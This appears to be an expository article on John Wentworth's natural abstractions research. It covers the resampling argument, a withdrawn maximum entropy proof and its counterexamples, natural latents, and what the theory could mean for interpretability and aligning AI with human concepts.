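Resampling preserves quantities such as averages only for a while. Suppose N instruments measure the length of a stick, each with a normal error of standard deviation σ, and the observer starts with no idea of the length. Each round redraws the length given the readings, then the readings given the length. After T rounds, the average reading has typically drifted by √(2T/N)·σ. With 10,000 instruments, the drift is a tenth of σ after 50 rounds and σ after 5,000. Whether the average counts as redundant in the limit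 depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows faster.

The appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, lists this choice and the exact meaning of the final state among the points that still need a definition. It also describes a system in which every variable has an exact copy, so all information, however trivial, is redundant. Redrawing several variables at once would avoid this, but would require choosing how many to redraw.

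The choice of variables also matters. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, two particles are either both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. Each particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into small neighbouring patches. Jenner doubted that this settles the matter, since physicists often use descriptions such as the centre of mass.

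Soares objected that Wentworth's theorem about redundant information required infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows from which to learn the concept "window". Wentworth later acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

### The resampling argument

In May 2022 Wentworth combined resampling with gKPD in a four-step argument. Let X⁰ be the initial state, X the state after many redraws, and F the quantity that resampling conserves.

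1. Resampling forgets everything except F, so the final state is a fresh draw from the prior among states with the right value of F. P[X | X⁰] equals P[X]/Z if F(X) = F(X⁰), and zero otherwise.
2. Wentworth claimed that this distribution factors over the original graph: P[X | X⁰] = Πᵢ P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i), X⁰]. Learning the initial state would then create no new direct connections between variables.
3. F(X) contains everything that X reveals about X⁰, so it is a sufficient statistic. If it is also small, gKPD applies, with X⁰ in the role of Θ.
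4. The resulting formula has a reference distribution as its base instead of the prior P[X]. An extra feature can absorb the difference. Leaving out the exception variables, the result is

P[X | X⁰] = P[X]·exp(λ(X⁰)·Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i))) / Z

This is the form in Wentworth's conjecture. The argument would also answer part of Soares's objection, because F is both the surviving information and the summary of the details, but it still has to assume that F is small. Wentworth noted that the exceptions remained a nuisance. He also warned that, with approximations, the quantities that survive resampling may differ from those in the telephone theorem.

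### The withdrawn proof

In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth said he had found "a satisfying proof of the maxent form" for natural abstractions on Bayes nets. He planned to write it up as a paper and implement the algorithms it implied. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong. They report in *Natural Abstractions* that the faulty part was the factorization theorem in step 2. Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false, not just the proof.

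A net with three variables is a counterexample to the factorization claim as he stated it. Let A and B be tosses of two fair coins, and let C record whether at least one landed heads. The only arrows run from A to C and from B to C. Suppose at least one coin starts as heads. If A is tails, redrawing B given A and C must give heads, and the same holds with A and B swapped, so the coins never both show tails and C never changes. In the long run, the pairs heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely. Each coin then shows heads with probability 2/3, but both show heads with probability 1/3 rather than the 4/9 that independence would give, so A and B are dependent even though the graph has no arrow between them.

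The claim also fails for undirected graphs, so connecting A and B and dropping the arrows would repair only this case. In one counterexample, six cells form a ring, each cell has colour 0, 1 or 2, neighbours must differ, and all 66 permitted colourings are equally likely. Each step round the ring in a fixed direction goes either up (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0) or down. Recolouring one cell can swap an up-step with a neighbouring down-step, but it can't change the number of either. Sixty colourings have three of each, and resampling that starts from one of them never reaches the other six.

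Among all 66 colourings, the two sides of the ring are independent once the colours of two opposite cells are known, but among the 60 they are not. For example, if the opposite cells are both 0 and one side goes up through 1 and 2, the other side must go down through 2 and 1.

Wentworth's proof sketch showed that each variable still depends only on its neighbours after resampling, then used the Hammersley-Clifford theorem to conclude that the whole distribution factors over the graph. That theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability. In a finite system, though, a quantity can stay unchanged through endless resampling only if some combinations have zero probability.

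Step 1 also conflicts with the conclusion. It gives zero probability to every state with the wrong value of F, while the exponential formula gives positive probability to every state the prior allows. The range of possible states depends on X⁰, as the range of the uniform distribution depends on θ, and gKPD does not cover such cases. As with exact and average energy in a gas, the conflict may become negligible in large systems with nearly independent parts, so the maximum entropy form might still hold approximately there. The resampling argument doesn't establish this, although the coins and the coloured ring don't rule it out.

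Later work on resampling addresses how to find good summaries, which Soares had called the hard part, rather than the shape of the distribution once the summary is known. It concerns natural latents, the variables that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use to ask when one agent's concepts must be functions of another's. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* keeps the data, redraws the summary variable, and sets out a bound on how much redundancy this can lose. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses redrawing to construct a summary. In its example of 1,000 rolls of a die, either half of the rolls reveals roughly the same information about the die's bias.

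## What the result would mean for interpretability and alignment

Interpretability researchers try to determine what the activity inside a neural network represents. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth argued that they also need mathematical descriptions of the things in the world that the network represents. Labelling part of a network "tree" helps little if nobody can say mathematically what a tree is. The maximum entropy form would have given such descriptions a common format.

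### What an interpreter would look for

In *Maxent and Abstractions*, the high-level variables are the Lagrange multipliers, up to relabelling. A gear spinning freely on its axle gives a concrete case. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a microscopic state of the gear is proportional to

exp(−E/(k_B T) + ΩL/(k_B T))

where E is the energy of the state, L is its angular momentum about the axle, T is the temperature and Ω is the speed of rotation. Both E and L are sums of contributions from small regions of the gear. The two multipliers, −1/(k_B T) and Ω/(k_B T), together fix the temperature and the speed. Someone examining a network trained on such gears would therefore look for two numbers, and for parts of the network that add up contributions from many small regions.

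The formula does not determine which two numbers the network will store. The speed, for instance, is the negative of a ratio of the multipliers. We could also replace E and L with two mixtures of them and adjust the multipliers to get exactly the same distribution. But the natural abstraction hypothesis requires minds to share a roughly discrete set of concepts, such as speed and temperature, rather than a continuous range of mixtures. *Natural Abstractions* points out that none of Wentworth's theorems shows that they do.

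The form would also reduce the memory needed to store abstractions. A full table of probabilities for a chair made of 100 patches of wood, each with 10 possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If the patches are independent given the summary, and the summary affects them through three sums of local features, far fewer numbers are needed. Each feature needs one value for each state of each patch, for a total of 3 × 100 × 10 = 3,000 numbers. Another 1,000 describe the patches at one reference value of the summary, and each further value of the summary needs only three multipliers.

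Most of this saving comes from independence. If the patches are independent given the summary, each value of the summary needs only 1,000 numbers, 10 probabilities for each patch, whatever the form of the distribution. The exponential form helps when the summary can take many values. For 1,000 values, separate lists would need a million numbers, while the exponential form would need about 7,000. If each patch also depends on two parents, the features need 300,000 numbers, which is still manageable, but the normalising constant Z may be very hard to compute.

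### Pointing an AI at human values

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes his plan for alignment, which is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, pick one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's search process towards it. He calls the last step "retargeting the search". This step assumes that the AI contains a search process whose target someone can change. Wentworth has conceded that this is a fairly strong assumption, but he expects researchers can relax it.

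Instead of human values as a whole, the goal could be corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, or doing what the user means. Wentworth considers it an empirical question which of these an AI can easily express in its own concepts. *Natural Abstractions* describes an especially fortunate case in which most AI systems learn human values as a simple concept, so that even crude alignment methods might work. If AI systems share only more ordinary human concepts, interpretability still becomes easier. If they share few, researchers may have to work harder to make them use human concepts.

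Values may be a harder case than gears. One commenter on the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, so they may not be natural for an AI. Soares similarly expected there to be very many natural abstractions, with a mind's architecture, training and objectives determining which ones it used. A proof of the maximum entropy form would not settle either point, because the form describes the details of a system given a concept, not which concepts a mind will care about.

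Jenner, Lang and Chan also doubted that interpretability has to wait for a theory of abstraction. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test guesses about what its internal activity means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth replied that this had worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in an image, and breaks down in the later layers of vision networks. He argued that a neural network is itself a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing the circuit and its inputs were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. Jenner agreed that the existing successes were small. He thought the theory would be most useful for identifying which parts of a network correspond to natural abstractions. A few training examples that activate such a part might then be enough to show what it means.

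### Objections to theories of this kind

One criticism of Wentworth's theorems applies whether or not the details follow an exponential family. The results about distant and redundant information concern infinite limits, while gears and windows are finite. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it before it reaches another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore discard the gear's speed, which is one of the concepts it was meant to explain. *Natural Abstractions* suggests asking instead whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether each level blends gradually into the next.

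Soares had complained that there are only finitely many windows. He also found a case in which an infinite system behaves differently from the limit of ever larger finite ones. The resampled measurements of a stick show the same difference, since the average reading drifts with any finite number of instruments but not with infinitely many. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not yet know the right way to handle finite approximations.

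The definitions also depend on how we divide the world into variables, as the two-particle example showed. Wentworth appealed to local interactions to rule out descriptions that mix distant patches, and added that how we describe the inside of each patch makes no difference. Jenner replied that many local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to one that mixes distant patches.

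Another problem is that information theory ignores how hard information is to use. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version of a concept contains all the information in the original, so a theory based on mutual information treats the two as equivalent. An interpreter who found only the scrambled version could not use it. Wentworth agreed, and said representation had become his main topic of research. The maximum entropy form would not have solved the problem by itself, because it fixes the high-level variables only up to relabelling, and scrambling is a kind of relabelling.

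A final objection is that the observer chooses the coarse-graining, the approximate description that throws away fine detail. Wentworth replied with his argument that smoothness favours leading digits. He acknowledged that observers might still keep different numbers of digits or use another notion of approximation, but he expected them to reach the same distributions if they agreed on which differences are small.

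Smoothness does not help an observer who can't detect a quantity. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any concept a system forms by observing the world, one could probably build another system whose sensors prevent it from forming that concept. For example, a system that cannot detect colour will not learn "blue". The hypothesis is only that minds learn subsets of the same concepts, so it can allow for this. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but learns it from a few examples. An alignment plan, however, requires the AI to have already learned the relevant concept, since researchers can't point to one it lacks.

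### Experiments

Wentworth set out to test the hypothesis on real systems, but he has published little experimental work. In 2022 he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. He wrote in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that this "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, and reported that this worked quite well. He did not write up either experiment.

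He later explained that the image network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He had counted the method as a success if it could "move any stuff in any natural way at all". In late 2023 he and Lorell set a higher standard by trying to build an image editor in which a user could change one meaningful thing, such as the position of a person's head, by adjusting a variable inside the network. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) reports that after three to four months the editor did not work very well, and that they learned little from the failure. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as those from the MNIST network. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

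Jenner, Lang and Chan proposed a more direct test on handwritten digits. A researcher would train a model of the images, then repeatedly redraw an image one pixel at a time and check what stayed the same. If the theory is right, a six should remain a six, perhaps in the same style of handwriting. They warned of serious problems, including that the model might give high probability to images that do not look like digits.

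The evidence on whether different networks learn similar concepts is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues that suggests modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But *Natural Abstractions* cites a 2015 study by Li and colleagues that found several features in one network but not in others. It also cites Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who in 2023 trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

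Convergence of this kind would support the claim about minds, but it would not test the maximum entropy form. Two networks trained on readings with Cauchy errors might well learn the same estimate of the underlying quantity, even though no short list of features gives the readings an exponential form. Testing the form requires examining how the low-level details vary once the summary is known, which comparing two networks' internal representations does not do.

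### Natural latents

After the proof of the maximum entropy form failed, Wentworth and Lorell turned to natural latents. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that neither agent observes directly. Suppose also that both latents satisfy mediation, which means X₁ and X₂ are independent once either latent is known.

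Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine it. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region provide almost no information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice can calculate her latent as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), and the two always agree. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if both are constant, so once Bob's latent is known, Alice's has only one possible value.

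Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. For the guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, each part alone must determine Alice's latent.

Unlike the telephone theorem, this result has an error bound for finite systems:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

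The left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. ε_med measures how much dependence Bob's latent leaves between X₁ and X₂, and ε_red is the maximum uncertainty about Alice's latent after seeing only one part. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth wrote that poor handling of approximation had been the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, and that natural latents "basically solved" it.

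In the paper's example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is unknown, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. She records the median of each batch, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the median of the first. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, the bound can be halved to 0.058 bits.

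The bias is harder to treat as a natural latent under this definition. No finite batch can determine all of its infinitely many digits, so one has to round it. If Carol records only whether the bias is above one half, either batch alone leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the answer. But the batches share nearly 4 bits of mutual information, and almost 3 bits remain once the answer is known. Finer rounding reduces this remaining dependence but makes the rounded value harder to recover from either batch.

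None of the theorems assumes an exponential family, and data can have an exponential form without containing a quantity that can be recovered from each part, and vice versa. For example, two large batches of readings with Cauchy errors have no short exponential form, but either batch pins down the underlying quantity closely enough to recover a rounded version of it. Two single readings with normal errors do belong to an exponential family, but if the errors are large, neither reading gives much information about the quantity.

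Natural latents still depend on the choice of variables. Suppose the two particles are on the same side of the origin, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Given the side, their positions are independent and uniform within one metre of the origin. The side is then an exact natural latent for the two positions. But if X₁ is the centre and X₂ the separation, there is no exact natural latent. The side can't be inferred from the separation, yet the two variables are dependent, because the particles can't be far apart when their centre is close to the origin. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into variables.

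An AI that predicts the world better than people do will disagree with them about some observations, so the theorem's guarantee applies only to the parts of the world where their predictions match. The AI's latent must also account for the connection between those parts. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and computing it could be as hard as inverting a one-way permutation.

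In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, but says that he and Lorell now focus mainly on finding the next one. He says the theory still lacks several things, including ways to represent the information in a natural latent, find the laws that connect high-level variables, and generate realistic low-level details from a high-level description. The maximum entropy form would have partly addressed the last of these, because it gives a formula for the probability of the details.
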